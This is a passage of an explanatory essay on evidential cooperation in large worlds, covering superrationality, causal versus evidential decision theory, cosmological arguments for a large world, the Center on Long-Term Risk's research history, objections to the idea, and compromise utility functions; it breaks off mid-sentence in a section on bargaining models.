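# Evidential cooperation in large worlds: should we act on the values of distant agents who reason as we do?

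## The argument and its history as a research question

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is the proposal that people should give weight to the values of agents in distant parts of the universe, whom they can never meet or affect, because doing so is evidence that those agents do the same for them. It combines an idea from decision theory, that similar reasoners tend to choose alike, with an idea from cosmology, that the universe is big enough to contain many similar reasoners. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Caspar Oesterheld, 2017) develops the proposal at length under the name multiverse-wide superrationality (MSR). Oesterheld wrote it for the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), now the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a group concerned with reducing suffering in the long-term future. If he is right, someone who wants to do as much good as possible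 by her own values should often work on things that matter more to other value systems than to hers.

### Playing against a copy

Two players in a prisoner's dilemma each choose, without talking, to cooperate or defect. Each gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the other gets nothing. Suppose a player learns that her opponent is an exact copy of her, deciding in exactly the same circumstances. Neither can influence the other, but if both decide deterministically, they will make the same choice, so it cannot happen that only one defects.

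Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act whose causal effects are best. The player's choice has no effect on the copy's, so she takes the copy's choice as fixed. If the copy cooperates, defecting pays $5 instead of $3. If the copy defects, defecting pays $1 instead of nothing. She should therefore defect, and so should the copy, which leaves each with $1. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act with the best expected outcome, weighting each outcome by its probability given that she performs the act. Given that she cooperates, the copy certainly cooperates too, and she gets $3. Given that she defects, the copy also defects, and she gets $1. She should therefore cooperate.

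No experiment will settle this dispute, because if the player cooperates and collects her $3, a causal decision theorist will reply that the copy was going to cooperate anyway and that she could have had $5. Oesterheld concedes this, though he finds the case against CDT much stronger than the case for it. He also concedes that more philosophers favor CDT, citing a survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers (2014) that asked about Newcomb's problem. In that puzzle, a predictor has already filled a box or left it empty, depending on what it predicted the player would do. About 30% of philosophers gave the CDT answer and about 20% gave the rival answer. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to side with CDT.

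Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, writes that functional decision theory and some variants of CDT, like EDT, favour cooperating with a copy. Even an ordinary causal decision theorist would want to cooperate in one special case. If she knew that someone would copy her tonight and make the copies play tomorrow, she would commit today to cooperating, because her commitment would cause the copies' choices. This reasoning does not extend to ECL, because distant agents are not copies of anyone on Earth, and no commitment made here has any effect on them.

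### The donation game

Exact copies are a limiting case. Oesterheld's main example is a game with 20 players who merely think alike about unusual decision problems. Each player cares only about her own money and chooses C or D without consulting the others. Choosing C gives every other player $2, and choosing D gives the player herself $5.

| What the other 19 players send | Payoff for sending C | Payoff for sending D |
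|---|---|---|
| All C | $38 | $43 |
| All D | $0 | $5 |
| *k* of them C | $2*k* | $2*k* + $5 |

Whatever the others do, D pays $5 more than C. Yet if everyone reasons that way, each player gets $5, whereas each would get $38 if everyone cooperated. Under EDT, sending C is better when a player should expect over 2.5 more of the other 19 players to cooperate if she sends C than if she sends D. That is a difference of about 13 percentage points in each player's probability of cooperating, so she does not need to be nearly certain about the others.

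Oesterheld adapted the game from one that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter ran with twenty friends. Hofstadter described it in his June 1983 *Scientific American* column, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (1985). He wrote to the friends and asked each to make a single choice, to cooperate or defect, which would count as that person's move in a prisoner's dilemma against each of the other nineteen. He told them to make as much money for themselves as they could. At the $3, $1, $5 and $0 payoffs given above, each player would have earned $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected, while a lone defector would have earned $95.

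Hofstadter hoped that every player would choose C. He argued that if reasoning alone determines the choice, every rational player will make the same one, just as a schoolgirl and a schoolboy in different states both find that 507 divided by 13 is 39. A player therefore only has to compare everyone choosing C with everyone choosing D. Some readers suspected that this required one player's choice to magically affect the others', so he asked them to imagine a pile of sealed envelopes containing other people's answers to the division. A pupil who corrects her own answer from 49 to 39 revises her opinion of what the envelopes already contain, without thinking that she has changed their contents. Hofstadter called reasoners *superrational* if they are rational, count on one another to be rational, and take this into account when choosing.

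Fourteen of the twenty defected and six cooperated, so the defectors received $43 each and the cooperators $15. Several of the cooperators had other kinds of reasons. One tossed a coin, and another did not want to go on record in an international journal as a defector. Scott Buresh found himself inclined to cooperate about a third of the time, assumed he was typical, and correctly predicted six or seven cooperators. He then defected, treating his inclination as evidence about what the others would do but not treating his final decision as evidence.

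The split counts against assuming that clever people facing the same puzzle will make the same choice, though it does not refute Hofstadter's view of what is rational. Some laboratory findings fit his view better. In a version of the dilemma that Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky devised, 97% of players defected when they knew that the other had defected and 84% when they knew that the other had cooperated, but only 63% when they did not know. That is what one would expect if people treat their own choice as evidence of the other's and stop doing so once they know what the other chose. The usual explanation, however, is that the players were irrational, and Oesterheld himself doubts that most people have strong intuitions of this sort. He infers that the decisions of those who take such reasoning seriously do not correlate strongly with the average person's.

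### How secure is the large world?

For that reason among others, Oesterheld thinks superrationality matters little between neighbours. People already know much about how those around them behave, so their own choices give them little new evidence about it. They also meet repeatedly, can reward or punish each other, and are not very numerous. None of this holds for agents too far away for any signal to reach. If there are enough of these agents, even a slight correlation with each could add up to more than everything a person causes.

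In this literature, a large world is any universe or multiverse that holds very many agents who can never interact with us. The most straightforward example is a universe where space is infinite. Oesterheld quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, who in 2003 called the spatially infinite model the simplest and most popular in cosmology. Light from beyond a certain distance has not had time to reach Earth, and Lukas Gloor writes in *Commenting on MSR, Part 1* (2017) that it would be an uncanny coincidence if the universe ended at the limit of what we can see. That is hard to dispute, but an infinite universe is an extrapolation. Measurements show that space is very nearly flat, which is consistent with either an infinite universe or an enormous finite one. In a finite universe, the number of similar agents depends on how rarely intelligent life arises, which nobody knows.

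Eternal inflation is a second route. Inflation is a burst of exponential expansion in the very early universe, and its eternal form keeps producing new regions, some with different physical constants. Physicists are divided even about the ordinary form. In the *Copenhagen Survey on Black Holes and Fundamental Physics* (2025), 34 of 77 respondents (44%) chose inflation as the likeliest solution to the puzzles it was meant to explain. The *Big Mysteries Survey* (2026) drew 1,675 responses, and 51% agreed that inflation happened, according to the University of Waterloo's *Largest-ever survey of physicists puts Standard Model of cosmology under scrutiny*. Eternal inflation is a further claim. The cosmologist Anthony Aguirre, in *Research Questions*, notes that a very short inflationary epoch would be enough to explain the observations, although generic models often give an immense or infinite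 one.

The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible result of a measurement occurs in some branch of reality, has less support. Oesterheld cited tentative polls that put its support among physicists between 10% and 50%. *Nature* has since run a much larger survey, which Gibney (2025) reported in *What does quantum mechanics say about reality?* According to the breakdown in Gizmodo's *After 100 Years of Quantum Mechanics, Physicists Still Can’t Agree on Anything*, 15% of respondents chose many-worlds. A universe that expands and collapses without end would also provide the distant agents the argument needs, since its civilisations would be separated in time. Few physicists favour that picture (6 of the 77 in Copenhagen), but 68% in the *Big Mysteries Survey* thought the big bang theory leaves open whether time had a beginning.

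ECL needs only one of these to be true, so the premise is safer than any single argument for it. Oesterheld adds a prudential reason. Someone who gives a large world a probability of one half should still decide mostly with that case in mind, because her choice is evidence about much more if the world is large. Someone who cares about average welfare should instead focus on the small-world case, where one person can shift the average more easily. But if the world already contains infinite value and infinite disvalue, no act seems to make the total better or worse. Gloor replies that this problem threatens every ethical theory that adds up value across the world, and he hopes someone will solve it. His reply answers the charge that ECL is especially vulnerable, but it does not solve the problem.

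### From the two premises to cooperation

In a world with many agents, the donation game has many players. Some of them decide as we do but want different things, and none can affect the others' choices. Oesterheld imagines someone who cares only about reducing involuntary suffering and lives where little of it is left. She can keep reducing it, which gains 1 unit by her own values, or help build a society of happy people who make art, do science and explore, which gains 100 units for agents elsewhere who value these things. If she acts only on her own values, she will keep reducing suffering.

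Another agent, living elsewhere, values art and interesting experience. Her world is already full of both, but it also has many lonely people, wars and suffering animals that nobody has attended to. She could relieve much of this suffering with little loss to her own aims. Her problem has the same structure as the suffering reducer's, and if the two think about such problems in the same way, each one's decision is evidence about the other's. Suppose each gains 1 if both pursue only their own values, and 100 if each helps the other's. Oesterheld's rule of thumb is to serve other agents' goals whenever those goals gain much more than one's own lose.

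The figures are stipulated, and they assume that units of value can be compared between agents, which Oesterheld grants is difficult. The gain comes from diminishing returns. Each agent has used up nearly all the easy ways to serve her own values where she lives, but none of the easy ways to serve the other's. The example also assumes that both agents care about what happens in places they will never see. An agent who cares only about her own surroundings gains nothing from this trade, because no one far away can affect them.

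The helper also doesn't need to be repaid by the agent she helps. Gloor stresses that an agent should benefit whichever values she is best placed to benefit, expecting that those best placed to benefit hers will reason likewise. With many parties, the natural generalisation is for all of them to pursue one weighted sum of everyone's values, a compromise utility function. The riskiest assumption is that agents' decisions stay correlated even when their values differ, which Gloor calls far from trivial. In its favour, he observes that effective altruists sometimes share values but disagree strongly about decision theory, or the reverse.

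ECL is easy to confuse with acausal trade, in which two agents who cannot communicate each model the other, for instance by studying the other's source code, and each cooperates only if the model shows that the other will. Because each agent must predict an agent who is predicting it, acausal trade leads to a regress that takes technical work to resolve, and writers usually discuss it for superintelligent AI systems. ECL requires no such model because an agent uses her own decision to predict what similar reasoners do, which is why Oesterheld thinks humans can already practise it.

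### From FRI report to dormant programme

Oesterheld's report appeared on 10 August 2017, and Gloor's shorter introduction followed the same year. Writers on the subject still used the name multiverse-wide superrationality (MSR) in 2018. By 2022 the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) was using evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). The newer name is more exact in one respect, because the argument can apply within a single universe if it is large enough.

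CLR at first listed the 2017 report as an example of its work in decision theory and formal epistemology, one of five areas on its *Priority areas* page, which was first published in August 2020 and later updated. In its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022*, CLR named ECL as one of three concrete research programmes, alongside conflict between AI systems, which took most of the effort, and a broad search for ways to reduce astronomical suffering. Emery Cooper was studying what ECL implies about which causes to work on. Daniel Kokotajlo left for OpenAI early in the year, after making significant progress on a model of ECL and on identifying the key cruxes for how much ECL should affect decisions. Much of this work stayed in unpublished notes, and CLR admitted that it had been less successful than it wished in getting the work to readers.

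More work came out soon afterwards. For 2023, an earlier version of CLR's *Overview* of the subject lists work by Treutlein and eight pieces by Lukas Finnveden, several of them on AI. The first version of Treutlein's game-theoretic model dates from 2018. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* (2024), an explainer by Chi Nguyen and Will Aldred, still recommends Oesterheld's report as the best resource on the topic.

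By then, CLR's research was moving to other topics. In *2025 Plans*, dated February, Taylor and Cook (2025) committed most of it to experiments with large language models. They wanted to build expertise and working relationships with AI companies and government institutes, because they expected many useful interventions to go through those organisations. Some related work continued, and in its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*, published that December, CLR reported writing up earlier research on how AI systems might avoid serious mistakes in acausal trade. Its *Summer Update 2026* covers two research streams, one on the personas of language models and one on bargaining between AI systems. The current version of the *Overview* states that ECL is "not currently one of our research priorities", a sentence absent from the earlier version.

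The reasons Taylor and Cook gave for the change concerned where a small organisation could have influence, and they do not count against the argument. Anthony DiGiovanni of CLR challenged the argument more directly in the same year. *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (DiGiovanni 2025) argues that agents may correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who do not.

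## Judging whether our choice is evidence about theirs

### How strong the correlation must be

Take two agents in the same position. Each can either gain *g* for her own values or give it up and gain *b* for the other's. Let P(C|C) be the probability that the other cooperates given that she herself cooperates, and P(C|D) the probability that the other cooperates given that she defects. Cooperating then has an expected value of P(C|C) × *b*, and defecting has an expected value of *g* + P(C|D) × *b*. Under EDT she should cooperate when

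*b* > *g* / (P(C|C) − P(C|D)).

Oesterheld gives this threshold in his 2017 report. It depends on the difference between the two probabilities, which is how much more likely the other agent is to cooperate if she does. This difference is her acausal influence on the other agent, since there is no causal link between them. If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, the difference is 0.6, and she should help whenever the other gains more than 5/3 times what she gives up. With an exact copy the difference is 1, so she should help whenever the other gains more than she gives up.

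A difference of 0.6 is a lot to expect with a stranger on another planet, but ECL does not need one that large, because one decision can be evidence about many strangers at once. If her cooperating is evidence that each of a billion agents is one percentage point more likely to cooperate, she should expect ten million more cooperators than if she refused. Even if each of them does only a little for her values, their combined help can be worth many times what she gave up.

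Some readers suspect a Pascal's mugging here, an argument in which a tiny chance of an enormous payoff outweighs every ordinary consideration. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a list of objections and replies that accompanies Nguyen and Aldred's explainer, answers that a person with only a small chance of influencing any given agent can still be confident of influencing a great many, if those chances are largely independent. Oesterheld compares this to a box of a million balls, each with a one in a thousand chance of being blue. Nobody can say which balls are blue, but almost certainly about a thousand are. The suspicion would be justified if the chances were strongly correlated, so that the person would probably influence nobody but had a slim chance of influencing everybody.

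The sum could also be negative. An agent who reliably did the opposite of what we do would cancel out one who did the same. Oesterheld doubts that such agents outweigh the others. Two agents who find the same argument convincing will usually act the same way, whereas a negatively correlated agent would have to follow our reasoning and then reverse its conclusion. A few contrarians may do that, but it is hard to see why many agents would.

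### Influence on those who share your values

A large enough world does not by itself make ECL worthwhile, because the distant agents whose decisions resemble ours include some who share our values. If we give up resources to help others, that is evidence that those agents do so too, which leaves fewer resources for what we value.

*Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* illustrates the trade-off with a toy model. There are a million agents, 10,000 of whom share your values. Each can take $1 for her own values or distribute $3 evenly among the values of all million agents. Your choice raises the probability of the same choice by 0.002 for each agent who shares your values and by 0.001 for each of the others. Since 1% of the agents share your values, each agent who distributes $3 gives your values three cents.

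| Expected money for your values from | If you defect | If you cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Your own choice | $1.00 | $0.03 |
| Influence on agents who share your values | $20.00 | $0.60 |
| Influence on agents with other values | $0 | $29.70 |
| Total | $21.00 | $30.33 |

Cooperating is better than defecting by about $9. The return comes almost entirely from agents with other values if you cooperate, and from agents who share your values if you defect.

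If your influence on like-minded agents stays at 0.002 and your influence on everyone else is *x*, cooperating yields $0.63 + $29,700*x*, which falls below $21 when *x* is less than about 0.0007. Cooperating is therefore the worse choice when your influence on agents with other values is less than about a third of your influence on those who share yours. The ratio is close to a third because cooperating turns $1 into $3. If it turned $1 into $10, the break-even ratio would be just under a tenth, so the argument is more robust when the gains from trade are larger.

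Adding agents does not change this ratio. If both influences were a hundred times weaker, defecting would be better in a population of a million, because your own dollar would outweigh everything else. But with a hundred times as many agents, the totals would again be about $21 and $30. In a large enough world, then, the decision depends on how the correlation divides between agents who share our values and agents who do not, and its absolute strength no longer matters.

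The model's simplifications favour cooperation. A draft of the explainer, Nguyen, Aldred and Wasil's *Cooperating with aliens and (distant) AGIs*, states the assumption that value systems are symmetric, meaning that each has equally many adherents and is neutral towards the others. In the example, a hundred value systems have 10,000 agents each, all facing the same calculation. Real value systems differ in size, and some conflict, so that money spent on one does harm by another's standards. The explainer calls the true ratio highly contested and takes no position on it, though Nguyen personally believes it is high enough to make cooperation worthwhile.

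### Do similar reasoners want similar things?

Oesterheld argues that the ratio is favourable because instrumental rationality, or skill in pursuing one's goals, is independent of the goals themselves. On that view, the suffering reducer and the art lover in his example can reason about ECL in the same way. If values did not affect correlation, both influences in the toy model would be 0.002, and cooperating would yield about $60, compared with $21.

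DiGiovanni rejects this. On his model of decision-making, shared values plausibly make the correlation much stronger, so ECL may give humans and early AI systems no reason to change what they do. He thinks the same is probably true of advanced superintelligences. For his objection to succeed in the toy model, shared values would have to make the correlation about three times as strong. The argument predates its publication in December 2025. DiGiovanni later wrote in a forum post that it "basically holds up", although he did not regard the subject as especially important.

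Jim Buhler makes what he describes as the same case in detail in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*. He wrote the piece in 2023, dates DiGiovanni's original to the same year, and warns that his own piece may no longer reflect his views. He accepts that humans should in theory practise ECL, but thinks that doing so would rarely change what they do. He argues that two agents' decisions are correlated only if both reject CDT, process information similarly enough to reach the same beliefs about whether they are correlated, and have met with compatible evidence. He thinks human thinking is too unstable for this to happen often. For example, Alice might respond differently to the same argument depending on her mood or on who presents it, so even her own decisions on different days might not be correlated.

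When two agents do meet all these conditions, Buhler expects the reason to be a common origin. He compares them to animals that look and behave exactly alike, which usually share an ancestor. Convergent evolution, in which unrelated lineages arrive at the same form, is much rarer. If the resemblance between correlated agents has a similar source, whatever made them reason alike has probably given them similar values too. Any whose values do differ from Alice's would have arrived at them by routes she has little hope of predicting.

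The instability of human thinking weakens Alice's correlation with everyone, including agents who share her values, so it doesn't change the ratio. Buhler also treats correlation as all or nothing for simplicity, but under EDT even a tiny shift in probability matters. The claim about common origins is more damaging because it does affect the ratio. Buhler allows that the gains might still be large if there are enough correlated agents, but in the toy model, multiplying the population also multiplies the returns to defection.

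Independence in Oesterheld's sense does not fully answer the point about origins. Because a good reasoner can have almost any goal, agents who reason like Alice but want different things are possible. They may still be rare, and Alice's decision may be weaker evidence about them than about agents who resemble her in every way. But a common origin is only a rough guide to values. People with nearly the same biology and education disagree about what matters, and as a small example, Gloor observes that effective altruists can share a decision theory without sharing values. The objection holds only if the difference exceeds a factor of three, or ten if the gains from trade are larger, and nobody has estimated it.

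Nguyen and colleagues give a different reason to expect correlation across values, which is that good reasoning may converge. Agents from unrelated civilisations should tend to find the objectively correct way to reason if there is one, and otherwise should still tend towards whatever makes agents successful. Some fraction would then accept cooperation with a copy, generalise from it, and discover something like ECL. This convergence is the counterpart of convergent evolution in Buhler's analogy, and the dispute depends partly on how strong it is.

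DiGiovanni also responds to the appeal to success, arguing that we cannot choose beliefs and decision theories by asking which perform best, because people who disagree about them also disagree about what it means to perform well under uncertainty. For example, requiring agents to avoid choices that are worse in every case rules out very little. If he is right, judging by success would leave many ways of reasoning open, and agents with different histories might settle on different ones. Convergence would also give advanced agents more reason than humans to treat their choices as evidence about others' choices, because humans have had little time to converge on anything in decision theory. Whether human decisions resemble those of AI systems is a separate question.

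### Different agents, different options

In the donation game, every player chooses between the same two letters. Distant agents have different options, none of them labelled as cooperation. The explainer argues that agents can still describe their choices more abstractly. Its example has three agents who know that they reason alike. One of them can either do nothing or clap her hands, which gives money to another. She can think of this as a choice between keeping money and giving it, and expect the others to redescribe their own choices in the same way, even though their actions look quite different.

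The broadest version is a single decision about whether to commit to promoting the values of everyone who practises ECL. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* depends heavily on this version. It assumes that the commitment is natural enough for many kinds of agent to think of it, that they can make it, and that their situations are reasonably similar when they do. If so, it does not matter how much their later actions differ.

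A commenter on the list called this a huge crux and was not persuaded. Intending to help other values doesn't make one's future self do it. When that future self has a concrete opportunity to help, the decision is evidence about agents facing a similar opportunity, but it may reveal nothing new about those who once considered the general commitment. People could make themselves more likely to help by other means, such as spending time with people who have different values, but the more particular the method, the fewer distant agents face the same choice. The list also mentions unpublished work which argues that differences in options are severe enough to make ECL irrelevant. Its own view is that these difficulties will probably shrink the benefits without eliminating them.

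Reasoning about ECL can also weaken the correlation that ECL depends on. Suppose Alice resembles another agent in every respect except that she has begun to reason about ECL. Their earlier resemblance may not extend to the decision she is now making. She needs a correlation that persists when she takes it into account, and she is most likely to have one with agents who are deliberating in the same way. Oesterheld therefore holds that helping agents who do not cooperate superrationally brings no superrational benefit in return.

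### What knowledge does to the evidence

Even a strong correlation between agents' choices can disappear once one of them learns what the others chose. In Oesterheld's example, a devious postal worker tells a player in the donation game what the others have sent before she posts her own reply. Her choice then gives her no new evidence about theirs, and D pays $5 more whatever she has learned, so under EDT she should defect, as under CDT. Shafir and Tversky's players likewise cooperated most often when they did not know what the other player had done.

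The postal worker case does not undermine ECL for now, because people know almost nothing about how particular distant agents decide. That may change, since a civilisation that learned to predict distant agents in detail would get less new evidence about them from its own decisions. This is one way ECL differs from acausal trade, where detailed knowledge of the other party helps. The potential loss of evidence is also a reason to think that an early commitment might be worth more than a late one.

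Self-knowledge can have the same effect. In a standard problem for EDT, Susan believes that smoking does not cause cancer but that one underlying condition tends to cause both. Smoking would be evidence that she has the condition, so EDT seems to tell her to abstain, which most people find absurd. Defenders of EDT reply that the condition works by giving her a desire to smoke. Once she has noticed this desire, or "tickle", smoking gives her no further evidence that she has the condition. This reply helps EDT, but the same reasoning can weaken the case for ECL. If distant agents cooperate because they share a cooperative temperament, an agent who notices this temperament in herself learns what she can about them before she chooses, and her choice adds no further evidence. The correlation that remains is between the deliberations themselves, when several agents weigh the same argument and none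 knows what she will conclude until she has finished.

Oesterheld's remedy for lost evidence is updatelessness, which means following the policy one would have chosen before receiving one's current information. Before the postal worker arrives, a player who expects the others to think as she does would want everyone to keep cooperating whatever they hear. If she adopts that policy, that is evidence that the others have too. An updateless player therefore sends C even after learning the others' replies and knowing that D would pay her $5 more.

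When she chooses, the updateless player does worse than she could, for the sake of a policy whose benefits she either has or hasn't already received. In *Anthony DiGiovanni's Shortform*, DiGiovanni doubts that rationality requires this. He draws on Brian Hedden's idea of time-slice rationality, according to which what a person ought to do depends on her beliefs and aims at that time, not on her earlier plans.

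In the problem known as Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver will rescue a stranded traveller only if he predicts that she will pay him when they reach town. In the desert she wants to be someone who will pay, but once she is safe in town she is better off keeping her money. DiGiovanni agrees that she has a reason to bind herself in the desert if she can, but he denies that she has any reason to pay in town if she has not done so. Defenders of updatelessness answer that people who reason as he does get left in the desert. Both sides describe the case correctly, but they disagree over whether to judge a person by her separate choices or by her policy as a whole.

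People considering ECL today can mostly leave open whether to be updateless. They know so little about distant agents that their own choices are still evidence about those agents' choices, even without updatelessness. The question matters more for what they should want their better-informed successors to do.

### If causal decision theory is right

None of these calculations applies for a causal decision theorist. To her, giving up $1 so that strangers' values can gain is a loss of almost $1. She can accept that her choice is evidence about the strangers' choices, but she denies that this kind of evidence is a reason to act.

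Her position also has awkward consequences. The philosopher Arif Ahmed describes an agent choosing between two bets on P, the proposition that the past had already determined that she would take Bet 2. Bet 1 wins $10 if P is true and loses $1 if it is false. Bet 2 wins $1 if P is true and loses $10 if it is false. CDT favours Bet 1 because the agent can't change the past and Bet 1 has the better payoff whether or not P is true. Yet if she takes Bet 1, she can be confident that P is false and that she has lost $1, while if she takes Bet 2, she can be confident of winning $1. Defenders of CDT have revised the theory to avoid this verdict, or have questioned whether the case is a genuine decision problem.

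William MacAskill and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Evidentialist's Wager* that an altruist need not settle whether CDT or EDT is true. She should treat this like any other uncertainty and weigh how much is at stake under each theory. Under CDT, her choice matters only through its effects, while under EDT it also matters as evidence about every correlated agent, which makes the stakes much higher. She should therefore usually act as EDT recommends, even if she thinks CDT is considerably more likely to be true.

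In the toy model, distributing the $3 costs your values 97 cents if CDT is true, because you give up $1 and get three cents back. If EDT is true, your values gain about $9.33. Anyone who gives EDT more than about a 9% chance should therefore cooperate. With a hundred times as many agents and the same influence on each, the required probability falls to about 0.1%.

The argument assumes that it makes sense to hedge between theories of rationality, so someone who thinks she should follow the theory she finds most plausible will not accept the argument. It also assumes a common scale on which a dollar gained under EDT counts for as much as a dollar lost under CDT, and neither theory provides one. The agent must care about what happens far away, as ECL already requires, and positive correlations must outweigh negative ones. If the world is infinite, she also needs a way to compare infinite totals.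 MacAskill and colleagues think that any view that avoids making most infinite worlds incomparable will probably support the Wager.

As the required probability shrinks, the case for cooperating is again open to the charge of Pascal's mugging. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* accepts this charge for someone who is nearly certain of CDT and cooperates only because the stakes would be enormous if she were wrong. But it argues that the arguments against CDT are too good for anyone to be that certain.

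The Wager doesn't answer DiGiovanni's argument, because it gives more weight to whatever EDT recommends. If we mostly influence agents who share our values, EDT recommends that we pursue our own aims.

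## Choosing a compromise among different values

If our choices are good enough evidence about what agents with other values choose, we still have to decide which of those agents to help and how much of our own aims to give up for each.

### Whom to help

As Gloor stressed, the agents we help need not be the ones who help us. Oesterheld shows why with two variants of the donation game. In one, the donation circle, each of six players either takes $2 or gives $5 to the next player in the ring. The player you help cannot repay you, but the player behind you faces the same choice as you. If you all think alike, giving leaves everyone with $5 instead of $2. With a weaker correlation, giving is worthwhile if the player behind you is over 40 percentage points more likely to give when you give than when you don't.

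In the donation ladder, players stand in a long line without knowing their positions, and each can help only players further down. No one can help the first player, but any given player probably has someone who can help her, so the same reasoning applies. Repeating the game would not produce ordinary reciprocity, because players could never return help to those who had helped them. Oesterheld imagines a civilisation that meets a much weaker one and could safely seize its resources. Sparing the weaker one is evidence that stronger civilisations do likewise, and the civilisation does not know how many stronger ones exist.

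This cooperation can break down if the players learn their positions. A player who learns that she is first has nothing to gain by giving. The second player can work this out, so she expects nothing from the first and keeps her $2, and the same reasoning applies to each later player. Updateless players would keep giving even after learning their positions.

Oesterheld would exclude from the compromise only agents who do not cooperate superrationally at all. A cooperator loses nothing under this rule if others adopt it too. Excluding more agents is risky. For example, if we exclude agents who are too weak to help us, that is evidence that stronger agents exclude us. The boundary is not sharp, because correlation comes in degrees. Oesterheld leaves open whether cooperators should form clusters with those they correlate with most. If those were mainly agents with the same values, the members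 of a cluster would have little to trade.

### One sum for everyone

In the donation game, every player has the same options and payoffs, so the fair deal is obvious. Oesterheld gives a less obvious case, in which three players can send each other cake. The first has one strawberry and one vanilla cake and likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry. The second has three vanilla cakes but likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla. The third has one strawberry cake and no preference. All three would be better off if the first ended up with one strawberry and two vanilla, the second with one strawberry, and the third with two vanilla. But infinitely many other divisions would also benefit everyone, and the players cannot discuss which to choose.

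His proposal is that all cooperators maximise the same compromise utility function, with a weight *λ* on each agent's utility function *u*:

*u*\* = *λ*₁*u*₁ + *λ*₂*u*₂ + … + *λ*ₙ*u*ₙ.

A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi supports using a weighted sum. Suppose that the compromise and each cooperator rank gambles by expected utility, and that the compromise ranks one gamble at least as high as another whenever every cooperator does. Then the compromise must be equivalent to a weighted sum of the cooperators' utilities, with no negative weights. The theorem does not determine the weights, and a cooperator could satisfy its conditions even by putting all the weight on her own values.

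Oesterheld argues that an agent should not favour her own values at all. Suppose two agents in symmetrical positions can each produce 10 units for themselves or 11 for the other. If each counts her own values 20% more, both will produce for themselves and get 10 units instead of 11. Treutlein proves more generally that when the possible trade-offs vary smoothly, some other set of actions would make everyone better off unless everyone maximises the same sum.

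If Alice and Bob maximize different weighted sums of their values, they trade those values off at different rates. Suppose Alice can produce three units of value for Bob by giving up one of her own, while Bob can produce only one for Alice by giving up one of his. If she gives up one and he gives up two, each gains one overall. Such trades remain possible until their rates of exchange are equal.

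A common weighted sum is easiest to maximise if each agent can do her part without knowing what the others are doing. This requires additive separability, meaning that an agent's utility is a sum of separate contributions from each part of the world. Valuing total happiness is separable, but valuing average happiness is not, and neither is wanting a theorem to be proved somewhere while having no use for a second proof. If everyone's values are separable, so is the weighted sum, and each agent can choose the local option that adds most to it.

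If values aren't separable, agreeing on the sum may not be enough to coordinate. Oesterheld adapts another of Hofstadter's games, in which twenty people receive a letter and those who reply win a billion dollars each, but only if exactly five reply. All twenty can agree that five replies would be best and still not know who should send them. If they reason identically and nothing distinguishes them, their best option is for each to reply with probability one quarter, which produces exactly five replies about 20% of the time. Oesterheld suspects, though, that most people who care about distant places have mostly separable values.

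### How much weight each value system gets

The seemingly fair choice of equal weights has no meaning until someone chooses a scale for each utility function. Multiplying a function by 100 leaves its owner's preferences unchanged but makes it count for 100 times as much in the sum. An obvious remedy is to score every agent's worst outcome as 0 and best as 1.

Oesterheld objects that this can leave some agents worse off than they would be with no deal. One agent might care overwhelmingly about an outcome that is rarely attainable, while another only sorts outcomes into good and bad. An ordinary decision might then change the first agent's score by 0.01 and the second's by 0.5. Both would spend nearly all their effort on the second agent's values, and the first would have done better alone. Differences in resources cause a similar problem. A millionaire who gives equal weight to a beggar's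 preferences devotes half her fortune to them and gets little in return.

Oesterheld therefore prefers weights that give every cooperator the same expected gain. This still involves comparing utilities between agents, but a mistake affects only how the gains are divided, and everyone still gains something. He does not settle how to measure a gain, or how much more should go to value systems that contribute more resources.

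Sometimes no choice of weights produces an acceptable compromise. In the cake example, maximising a weighted sum gives all of each flavour, strawberry or vanilla, to the player who gets the most weighted utility from it. Unless there are ties, at least one of the three players therefore gets no cake, whatever the weights. This happens because each player enjoys her last slice as much as her first, and the problem is less severe when each extra slice adds less utility than the one before.

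Oesterheld also considers it promising to scale utility functions so that they all have the same variance. Treutlein gives a counterexample with two players. The first can give up 1 unit to provide the second with 3, while the second can do nothing to benefit the first. Their utilities already have the same variance, so the method adds them without rescaling. The sum is highest if the first player gives up her unit, even though she gets nothing in return. Treutlein concludes that it is better to pick an outcome from which everyone gains, and then work out which weights it corresponds to.

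### Agreeing before the facts are known

Whether a deal benefits everyone can depend on when they make it. In one of Oesterheld's examples, two agents will each get to press one of two buttons on a remote-controlled cake maker. An agent can send itself one cake or send the other agent 1.2 cakes. The machine makes only one flavour, and today the agents consider strawberry and vanilla equally likely. Agent 1 gets 2 units of utility from a strawberry cake and 1 from a vanilla cake, and agent 2 has the opposite tastes.

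| Rule that both follow | Agent 1 if strawberry | Agent 1 if vanilla | Expected utility for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep your own cake | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Always give to the other | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Maximise the plain sum | 4.4 | 0 | 2.2 |

Maximising the plain sum means sending all the cake to whoever likes the flavour more. If the machine makes strawberry, agent 1 keeps her cake and receives 1.2 more. If it makes vanilla, agent 2 gets everything. Both agents should prefer this rule before they know the flavour.

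The next day they learn that the flavour is vanilla. Agent 1 now gets nothing from the deal, although she could have had 1 by keeping her cake. She would prefer to double the weight on her own utility, because both agents would then give to each other and she would get 1.2. But agent 2 would have objected in the same way if the flavour had been strawberry. If they renegotiate whenever the deal turns out badly for one of them, neither can expect the 2.2. The deal therefore holds only if both are updateless.

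Oesterheld doubts that the weights in ECL would shift much in this way. An agent could learn that a compromise was bad for her values only if she knew what decisions cooperators face throughout the multiverse and how those decisions affect each value system. He still thinks cooperators should become updateless before they come across such information.

### Bargaining with unknown agents

Real cooperators do not know who the other parties are. Treutlein's model therefore sorts agents into types, each with particular values and opportunities. If there are *n* agents, the expected utility of an agent of type *t* is

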